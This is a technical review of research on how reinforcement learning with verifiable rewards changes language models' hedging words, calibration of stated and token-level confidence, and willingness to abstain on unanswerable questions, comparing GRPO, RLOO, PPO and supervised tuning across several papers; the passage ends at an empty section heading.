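Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted how often models used ten words, including "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "check", before and after GRPO training on maths. The count rose slightly in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already used these words about 180 times per response. In Qwen3-8B, it fell with thinking mode on and rose quickly with that mode off. GRPO therefore does not consistently remove words of doubt.

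The same team then penalised these words directly by setting the advantage of each such token to −0.5 or lower during GRPO training, even in correct rollouts. Responses became shorter and less accurate. This fits the case in which "wait" leads to a useful check, since rewarding only correct answers can still reinforce a word that helps the model reach them.

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, also found little change when they rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for correctness alone. They trained it to find the best explanation for some evidence, and a language model scored its reasoning on ten other datasets. The score for uncertainty markers rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while the score for considering several explanations fell from 1.22 to 1.16. Adding rewards for covering the evidence and reasoning from it towards an explanation raised the two scores to 1.37 and 1.53.

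The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. Low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" were far more common in rollouts with a negative advantage, and GRPO gradually eliminated them. When Huang and colleagues added a term that protects plausible low-probability tokens in such rollouts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used these words more often than under plain GRPO, and its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 60.2%, against 57.4%.

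Under plain GRPO, the remaining uses of "Wait" clustered where the model already gave the next word a high probability. The word had become more a fixed pattern than a response to uncertainty. A count of hedging words can therefore stay level while the words become less informative. These experiments mostly concern words within the reasoning, where doubt can still change the answer, so they provide little evidence about caveats in a finished answer.

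### Overconfidence from GRPO's normalisation

GRPO can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours honest probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

The problem comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the rollouts in a group state 70% while the other half state 90%. If the event happens, the rewards before division are −0.36 for 70% and −0.11 for 90%, so 90% does slightly better. If it doesn't, they are −1.20 and −2.30, so 90% does much worse. The honest forecast of 70% therefore earns more on average, −0.61 compared with −0.76.

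But when a group contains two equally common rewards, normalisation always turns them into +1 and −1, no matter how far apart they were. The 90% forecast gets +1 in the 70% of cases where the event happens and −1 in the other 30%, so it averages +0.4. The 70% forecast averages −0.4. Normalisation removes the extra penalty for a confident mistake, so training favours the overconfident forecast. Bereket and Leskovec show that the bias grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

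They first tested this on simulated events in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. GRPO pushed the forecasts to 1%, the lowest value available, when the true rate was below one half, and to 99%, the highest, when it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect in a laboratory experiment. The table includes RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

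| Algorithm | ECE, simulated events | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Bereket and Leskovec measured accuracy by counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction that the event would happen. All four algorithms were about equally accurate, at 75% on the simulated events and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference in calibration.

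Removing the division fixes this problem because honest forecasts already earn the highest average log reward. It would not fix the 60/40 example, where always answering A earns the highest average reward. In large groups, normalisation changes the average step in that example from $0.2\,q(1-q)$ to $0.2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The step keeps the same direction but is about ten times larger at $q = 0.99$. For a right-or-wrong reward, normalisation therefore speeds up the concentration but doesn't cause it. The finding matters more for rewards that score stated confidence. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score, though they didn't train a model with it.

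### Training a model to give several answers

Another approach changes what counts as a response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list several different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward counts the correct answers in the list and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_i \text{ correct}] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(q_i - \mathbb{1}[a_i \text{ correct}]\bigr)^2$$

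Here $K$ is the number of answers, $a_i$ is an answer and $q_i$ is its stated confidence. In the 60/40 example with $K = 2$, a response that lists both A and B always contains the correct answer. Confidences of 60% and 40% give an expected reward of 0.76, while 100% and 0% give 0.60. Training can still concentrate all the probability on one response, but that response states both answers with their 60% and 40% confidences.

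Puri and colleagues used three answers per response on three datasets: DDXPlus, where a patient's symptoms can fit several diagnoses; HotPotQA, with one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed; and MBPP, which contains programming tasks that allow different solutions. When they drew 30 diagnoses per case, a model trained to list several answers gave about eight different diagnoses on average, while a model trained with ordinary RLVR gave four.

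The table shows the ECE of the top answer, with and without the term for confidence in the reward.

| Training | DDXPlus | HotPotQA, modified | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, correctness and confidence | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, correctness and confidence | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

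Listing three answers reduced the error even without a reward for accurate confidence, though only slightly on MBPP. But on DDXPlus, a single-answer model trained with that reward achieved most of the same improvement. Listing three answers also made the top diagnosis less accurate there when correctness was the only reward: it was right 42% of the time, against 50% for the single-answer model. On MBPP, the top answer's accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

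On the modified HotPotQA questions, the model tended to give its three listed answers confidences that added up to 100%. Each question had one correct answer, and the three listed answers included it less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been much lower. The model left too little probability for the possibility that all three answers were wrong, and training didn't correct this.

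## Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct way to test whether RLVR makes a model overconfident is to measure the same model before and after training. Damani and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, whose trained version was the earlier example of a model that is always certain. They trained two copies of the base model, one on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and the other on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Two thirds of the HotpotQA questions lacked at least one of the paragraphs needed for the answer.

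### Qwen2.5-7B before and after training

The table lists the error rate beside the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence because the two are equal when that confidence is always 100%.

| Training data | Test data | Model | Error rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Base | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | After RLVR | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
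| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Base | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | After RLVR | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Maths | Three maths datasets | Base | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Maths | Three maths datasets | After RLVR | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | Base | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | After RLVR | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 after training, even though the model appears to have become more confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. Under that assumption, average confidence rose from about 93% to 100%, while accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. ECE fell because accuracy rose 23 points and confidence could rise only seven before reaching 100%.

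The six other datasets show the rise in confidence more clearly, because training on HotpotQA hardly changed average accuracy on them but raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy stayed at 39.5% while ECE rose from 0.51 to 0.60. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, ECE rose from 0.00 to 0.09 and AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.50. ECE after training was that low only because the model got 91% of the questions right.

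When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the base model gave the wrong name with 95% confidence. The trained model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

The maths-trained copy ended up nearly the same. On maths, its ECE was almost equal to its error rate and its AUROC was no better than chance. On the five other datasets, its accuracy rose by almost five points, which should have lowered ECE, but ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.49. These five included HotpotQA, which this copy hadn't trained on. Accuracy there rose from 39.7% to 49.7%, but ECE still rose from 0.53 to 0.55. ECE can slightly exceed the error rate, as it does here, if some right answers get low confidence.

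Average confidence rose by only about seven points, so some of the rise may come from how Damani and colleagues asked for confidence. The base model's prompt told it to write its confidence in a tagged field. The RLVR-trained models had learned a format without such a field, so they completed the unfinished sentence described earlier. The base model was given that sentence only when its response contained no valid confidence.

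### Rising token confidence in Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues tracked token confidence while training Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO. The model had already gone through instruction tuning and other post-training, and they used the mode in which it skips long reasoning. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance across responses fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

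Positive calibration error, the paper's measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper discusses these numbers alongside results for AIME 2024, but its full results show that they are averages over five maths benchmarks. On AIME 2024 alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505. The averages for stated confidence fell.

| Average over five benchmarks | Token, before | Token, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
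|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |

ECE fell for both stated and token confidence as accuracy rose by about 11 points. But the AUROC of stated confidence also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, so the percentages the model wrote became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of token confidence fell on four of the five benchmarks but stayed between 0.69 and 0.85, so token confidence was still quite informative.

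The overconfidence figures need some caution. Positive calibration error adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE under the formula that Ma and colleagues print. Yet they report a positive calibration error of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. A different formula, which averages over the overconfident answers alone, could give such values. The curve of average confidence doesn't fit the calibration results either. The trained model was right 42.5% of the time on AIME 2024, so the curve's average confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the reported value is 0.370. The curve and the table must use different responses or different ways of computing confidence. The evidence therefore better supports the direction of the change in token confidence than the size of the overconfidence.

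### Supervised tuning compared with GRPO

Both of these comparisons began with models that were already overconfident. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) asked whether another form of training would have corrected this. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI's content moderation dataset, where the task was to label a prompt as safe or unsafe. Supervised tuning used a prediction loss on the correct label, while GRPO used the usual right-or-wrong reward. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the single token that states the decision, such as "B" or "unsafe".

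Each cell of the table gives accuracy and then ECE.

| Model and task | Starting model | Supervised tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, CommonsenseQA | 67.5%, 0.30 | 68.6%, 0.07 | 73.7%, 0.24 |
| 8B, CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.17 | 81.3%, 0.06 | 83.8%, 0.15 |
| 1.7B, moderation | 82.2%, 0.16 | 83.7%, 0.04 | 87.8%, 0.12 |
| 8B, moderation | 81.8%, 0.17 | 88.1%, 0.04 | 88.8%, 0.11 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test set, including two test sets the models had not trained on. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of this to higher accuracy, because confidence stayed clustered near 1. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA, for example, ECE was about 92% of the error rate before GRPO and 93% after. The models were already overconfident before GRPO and remained so. Supervised tuning gave a lower ECE than GRPO in every combination.

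To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. They conclude that GRPO had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

They then tested where this certainty comes from. When a model had reasoned to one label, they replaced that reasoning with its reasoning for a different label, taken from its response to another question. The decision switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was again close to 1. The model therefore extracts its decision from the reasoning, which supports Damani and colleagues' explanation for the high token probabilities of final answers. The decision token's probability reflects how clear the conclusion of the reasoning is.

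This limits what the high probabilities reveal about the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to "safe" in 38 of 64 responses and "unsafe" in 26, and the model assigns the decision token a probability of 0.99 each time. Token confidence is 99% in every response, but sampling confidence in "safe" is only 59%, because the uncertainty is in which reasoning the model produces.

The extraction finding also complicates the comparison with supervised tuning. The supervised models gave the label immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the two groups differed in both the training objective and the text that preceded the decision. The models that trained on a prediction loss and answered immediately were better calibrated, as Nakkiran and colleagues' theory would predict, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two differences.

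Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, come closer to separating the two, because all their models reason before answering. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems using either supervised tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, or distillation, in which the larger model supplies a target for every token the smaller one writes. Their confidence score measures how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few candidates for the next token.

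Measured before any reasoning, this score should be higher for problems the model goes on to solve. Its average AUROC was 0.594 in the starting model and 0.320 after GRPO, compared with 0.526 after supervised tuning and 0.644 after distillation. An AUROC below 0.5 means the GRPO model tended to be more confident on the problems it failed. However, the score at that point reflects only the model's confidence in its first token, which may have little to do with the problem's difficulty.

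The order was different when the models reasoned in full. Li and colleagues averaged the score over each response, kept the most confident 10% of responses to a problem and took the most common answer among them. Compared with ordinary majority voting, this raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% and lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. The GRPO model's confidence was therefore more useful for choosing between finished responses. This tests only how well confidence ranks responses, so the GRPO model could still have been overconfident on average.

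Two other 2026 papers compare checkpoints from different kinds of training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with each method and found that supervised tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and preference tuning with DPO degraded it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted wrong answers with high token probabilities at successive stages of Tulu 3's training. Their rate after RLVR was 3.83%, which was 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above the rate after DPO, implying rates of about 0.3% for the base model and 2.8% after DPO. RLVR added confident errors, but most of the increase came before training used the checker.

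### Better stated confidence in reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts from the same four families, at about 32 billion parameters, on six test sets of 1,000 questions each. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge, and the other four contain difficult multiple-choice questions, half of them in maths.

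The models had to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and then choose one of ten labelled ranges, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). In 33 of the 36 combinations of reasoning model and test set, the reasoning model did better on ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were about equally accurate (72.7% and 71.8%), but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. The instruction-tuned model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges, while the reasoning model spread its answers more widely. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its counterpart but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

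The count of 33 is slightly too high. The full results contain another exception on the maths part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105 and the instruction-tuned model 0.094. The main results also give identical numbers for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 (in thinking mode) on every test set, which suggests a copying error. Neither problem changes the overall pattern. In a separate test where models chose a verbal label without a percentage, Qwen3 again had a much lower ECE in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode (0.079 compared with 0.169 on TriviaQA).

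Yoon and colleagues attribute the advantage to "slow thinking" (considering alternatives, checking answers and backtracking). They stopped models at successive points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. As the reasoning progressed, calibration generally improved in the reasoning models but not in the instruction-tuned models. They then used GPT-4.1 to remove expressions of doubt or backtracking from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, and had R1-Distill-Qwen state its confidence after reading the edited text.

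| Reasoning before the answer | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

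Removing alternatives and backtracking did the most damage of the three edits. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model more overconfident but improved its AUROC. On TriviaQA, it then gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were not. The hedging phrases therefore affected how confident the model was, but it could separate right from wrong answers without them. However, the backtracking edit kept only the passages that supported the final answer. A one-sided argument gives a model good reason to be more confident, so the drop in calibration may partly reflect the missing evidence rather than the missing style of thinking.

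Yoon and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned models three examples of slow thinking from R1-Distill-Qwen in the prompt. Calibration improved in all three models. The effect was large in GLM-4, where ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. The models received no further training, so thinking at length can improve the calibration of stated confidence without RLVR.

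That result also shows why the main comparison can't isolate the effect of a checker, since the models compared differ in much more than the reward. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained by supervised learning on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so a checker influenced it only indirectly, through R1. The instruction-tuned models it was compared with may already have lost calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in several ways and found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models, regardless of chat format. But Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally improved stated confidence, so the evidence conflicts. Either way, doing better than an instruction-tuned model doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserved the base model's calibration.

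One pair of models in Yoon and colleagues' results comes closer to a before-and-after test. The company Skywork made OR1-Preview by training R1-Distill-Qwen-32B further with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. OR1-Preview's ECE was 0.01 higher than R1-Distill-Qwen's on TriviaQA and 0.02 higher on NonambigQA. On the four multiple-choice sets, its ECE was between 0.01 and 0.06 lower, and it was also more accurate. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE varied by similar amounts when Yoon and colleagues resampled the factual questions, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.021. Further training with a checker seems to have changed stated confidence very little in a model that already produced long reasoning.

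### Longer reasoning and higher confidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models became more overconfident as the amount of reasoning was raised from low to medium to high, especially on the questions they got wrong. They tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models answered questions from five datasets, including GPQA and SimpleQA, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers.

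Some of the increase in confidence on wrong answers could come from a change in which answers are wrong. If more reasoning corrects a model's easier mistakes, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones where the wrong reasoning looks convincing. Average confidence on wrong answers can then rise even if confidence on each question stays the same. Mei and colleagues also had no versions of these models from before reinforcement learning, so their results show that reasoning models can be overconfident, but not that RLVR caused it.

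They also tried a second pass, in which a model reads the first response and its reasoning and gives a new confidence in the original answer. The more critical prompts told it to look for flaws. This improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so reviewing an answer doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence.

Yoon and colleagues' results are compatible with this. When they added "Wait" after reasoning models had finished, to make the models continue, calibration didn't consistently improve. A normal amount of reasoning can still improve calibration over none, even if adding much more doesn't help.

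Later papers partly support both sides. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets make models overstate their confidence. It sets those budgets in the prompt, for example by asking for two or three sentences of reasoning, so it tests the effect of longer answers rather than of reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which accuracy fell sharply with larger budgets while confidence remained high. Overconfidence increased because the model made more mistakes, not because it became surer of the same answers.

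*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual and science questions. It attributes this to such questions needing little multi-step reasoning. But Yoon and colleagues found a clear advantage for reasoning models on TriviaQA, which both papers used. They made three of their models reason about their confidence, a step those models would otherwise have skipped, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The advantage for reasoning models therefore does not appear under every test.

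### Why the results differ

How much further confidence can rise depends on the starting model. Damani and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar datasets, ECE stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2 and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.62. Neither model showed an increase in ECE like Qwen2.5-7B's, from 0.40 to 0.46. OLMo-2 was nearly always certain before training, as its ECE of 0.48 was close to its error rate of 0.52, so its confidence had little room to rise. These results weaken the claim that RLVR generally makes stated confidence less reliable on new tasks, but RLVR did not fix the overconfidence in either model.

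The results also depend on which confidence signal is measured and how the evaluator asks for it. In another test by Yoon and colleagues, models wrote a bare number instead of choosing a labelled range. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models lost their advantage in ECE in three of four pairs. R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.380 and its instruction-tuned counterpart 0.374, while GLM-Z1 scored 0.306 and GLM-4 0.217. All four reasoning models still had a higher AUROC, by 0.07 to 0.15, so they remained better at ranking their answers, but their numbers were too high. Damani and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both asked for numbers from 0 to 100, which may be one reason their models look more overconfident.

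Testing on familiar tasks can hide a rise in confidence, because the accuracy gains that lower ECE are largest on questions like those in the training set. On unfamiliar tasks, the confidence can carry over without the accuracy, as happened when the HotpotQA-trained Qwen2.5-7B was tested on GPQA. A developer who measured only ECE on the training task would have seen an improvement in two of the three models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. The third, Qwen3-8B, gained less than two points in accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.36.

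The last difference is how much reasoning the model writes before it states its confidence. The HotpotQA-trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 92 tokens per response, which left little room to consider alternatives. Damani and colleagues prompted the same model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other datasets, where the base model's ECE was about the same, at 0.40. Rewarding accurate confidence during training reduced ECE much further, as a later section describes.

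R1-Distill-Qwen's better calibration also depended on the reasoning it wrote for each question. With that reasoning cut off, its ECE was 0.150 on TriviaQA and 0.359 on NonambigQA, worse than the 0.129 and 0.297 of the instruction-tuned model, which was still allowed to reason. A checker rewards that reasoning only when it leads to a correct answer.

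## Abstention after reinforcement learning

A right-or-wrong reward gives nothing for "I don't know", so training against a checker should reduce abstention more directly than it reduces other signs of doubt. To test this, researchers need questions for which declining is the right response. Most use questions that nobody could answer, such as a maths problem with a number missing. Declining is also right when an answer exists but the model doesn't know it, such as a stranger's birthday. A model could learn to spot missing numbers and still make up birthdays, so a result for unanswerable questions may not hold for unknown facts.

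### Refusal rates before and after maths training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four models refused unanswerable questions before and after RLVR. To create these questions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition maths problems. o3-mini could delete a key condition, make it vague or impossible (a machine that fills 30 cans "every 0 minutes"), ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. It could also leave a problem unchanged if none of these edits suited it.

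In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The only solution is that the numbers ran from 1 to 69 and 7 was erased. The rewritten problem leaves out "starting from 1". The old solution still fits, but so does a list from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and gave 37 as its final answer.

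Two of the researchers checked a random sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged 86.93% valid, so about one in eight of the rewrites used for training may have been flawed. The two often disagreed before discussing their verdicts, which shows how hard it is to tell whether a competition problem is unanswerable. For testing, the team used 246 human-verified rewrites, 600 unanswerable word problems from the UMWP dataset, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from the SelfAware dataset, such as "where are all aliens located?"

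The researchers trained two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned ones (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) for 200 steps of PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. The prompt told the models to box "I don't know." if they didn't know the answer. This instruction makes the models more likely to sample refusals, which the reward can discourage.

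Refusals fell in all four models on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the trained model refused at most 2% of the questions.

Training mostly removed a tendency to abstain that was already weak, since even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had attempted 70% of the UMWP problems beforehand. The measure is also strict, counting only a boxed "I don't know" as abstention. A response that said "the problem doesn't say where the numbers start" and then boxed 37 would count as an answer.

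### Storing "I don't know" as the correct answer

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. For these, a boxed "I don't know." received a reward of 1 and any other answer received 0. Each table cell shows the result of ordinary training, then the result with the 10% mixture.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, rewritten problems | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
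|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 1%, 73% | 70%, 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 2%, 90% | 72%, 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 0%, 75% | 43%, 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 0%, 1% | 70%, 70% |

The smallest model barely changed, but its average refusal rate rose to about 90% with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by a few points or not at all. The largest losses were on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, where the four models lost between 3 and 10 points.

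This repair is still exact-match training, and the only change is that the stored answer is sometimes "I don't know." An exact-match checker can therefore reward refusals. They disappeared under ordinary training because "I don't know" was never the correct answer to any training problem.

A short calculation shows how the mixture affects problems that do have answers. Suppose a model thinks a problem has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability $p$ if it were answerable. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so refusing is better when

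$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, $u$ is the share of unanswerable problems in training. When that share is 1%, refusing is better than answering only if the model has less than about a 1% chance of solving the problem. The cutoff rises to 11% when the share is 10%, and to 43% when it is 30%. At 50%, refusing is better on every problem that the model isn't certain to solve.

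The measurements fit this pattern. With a 1% share, refusals stayed about as rare as before. A 50% share lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% at every share, which suggests that it learned to recognise many of the unanswerable problems.

If a model recognises unanswerable problems perfectly, $u$ is 0 on every answerable problem, and guessing is again the better choice however small $p$ is. The mixture teaches a model to notice missing information. It encourages the model to admit ignorance on answerable problems it can't solve only to the extent that it confuses them with unanswerable ones.

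Shi and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, because refusals also rose on SelfAware, which has nothing to do with maths. But all the SelfAware questions in their test are unanswerable, and all five answerable test sets consist mainly of maths. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware with no loss of accuracy on the other sets. The 99% refusal rate on SelfAware could therefore reflect either good judgement or blanket refusal.

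### Abstention on a wider range of questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion or concern events after the model's training data ends. Others leave out essential information, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. For maths and science, the paper took problems from existing tests and deleted everything before the final question.

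A language model judged whether each response abstained, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. It counted caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers as abstention, so this test doesn't require an exact phrase, unlike the one that uses the boxed "I don't know." The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

The most direct evidence about checkers comes from Tulu 3, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Recall mostly rose during supervised tuning and the preference tuning that followed, then fell during RLVR, which used maths problems and instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues report consistent results for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. However, abstention can also decline without a checker. On questions with missing context,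 recall had already dropped sharply during supervised tuning, possibly because the training examples included few such questions.

The paper's best-known result is an average drop in abstention of 24% in two reasoning models, compared with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. R1-Distill-Llama-70B was compared with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. The drop also appeared in maths and science, the models' main training subjects. But both reasoning models learned by imitating written solutions, with no checker scoring their own attempts. If nearly all those solutions end in a definite answer, imitation alone could teach a model to stop abstaining. The 24% figure is therefore evidence about training on worked solutions, and is weaker evidence about exact-match rewards than the smaller comparison within Tulu 3.

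DeepSeek used the same base model to build V3, a general chat model, and R1, a reasoning model trained heavily with checkers. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested both on three sets of unanswerable questions.

| Questions refused | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test, unanswerable | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-QA, unanswerable | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable | 72.1% | 63.8% |
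| Abstain-Test, answerable | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Abstain-QA, answerable | 4.3% | 0.2% |

R1 refused less often on every set, including the answerable questions, where fewer refusals are an improvement. This looks like a general shift towards answering. The two models differ in other parts of their training, so checkers may not explain the whole shift.

Reasoning for longer didn't restore abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens and then made it answer. Accuracy rose with more reasoning, but abstention stayed level on one set of unanswerable maths problems and declined on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

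Yet the reasoning often contained doubt. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning along with the final answer, even where the answer was definite. Someone who reads only the final answer can therefore miss the model's doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

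A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) can recover some of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one describing situations in which a model shouldn't answer, and it raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without significantly increasing needless abstention. They don't expect a prompt to fix how models reason about uncertainty. But the result suggests that part of the decline is a change in default behaviour, since a model must be able to recognise these situations to follow the prompt.

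### Refusing and explaining what is missing

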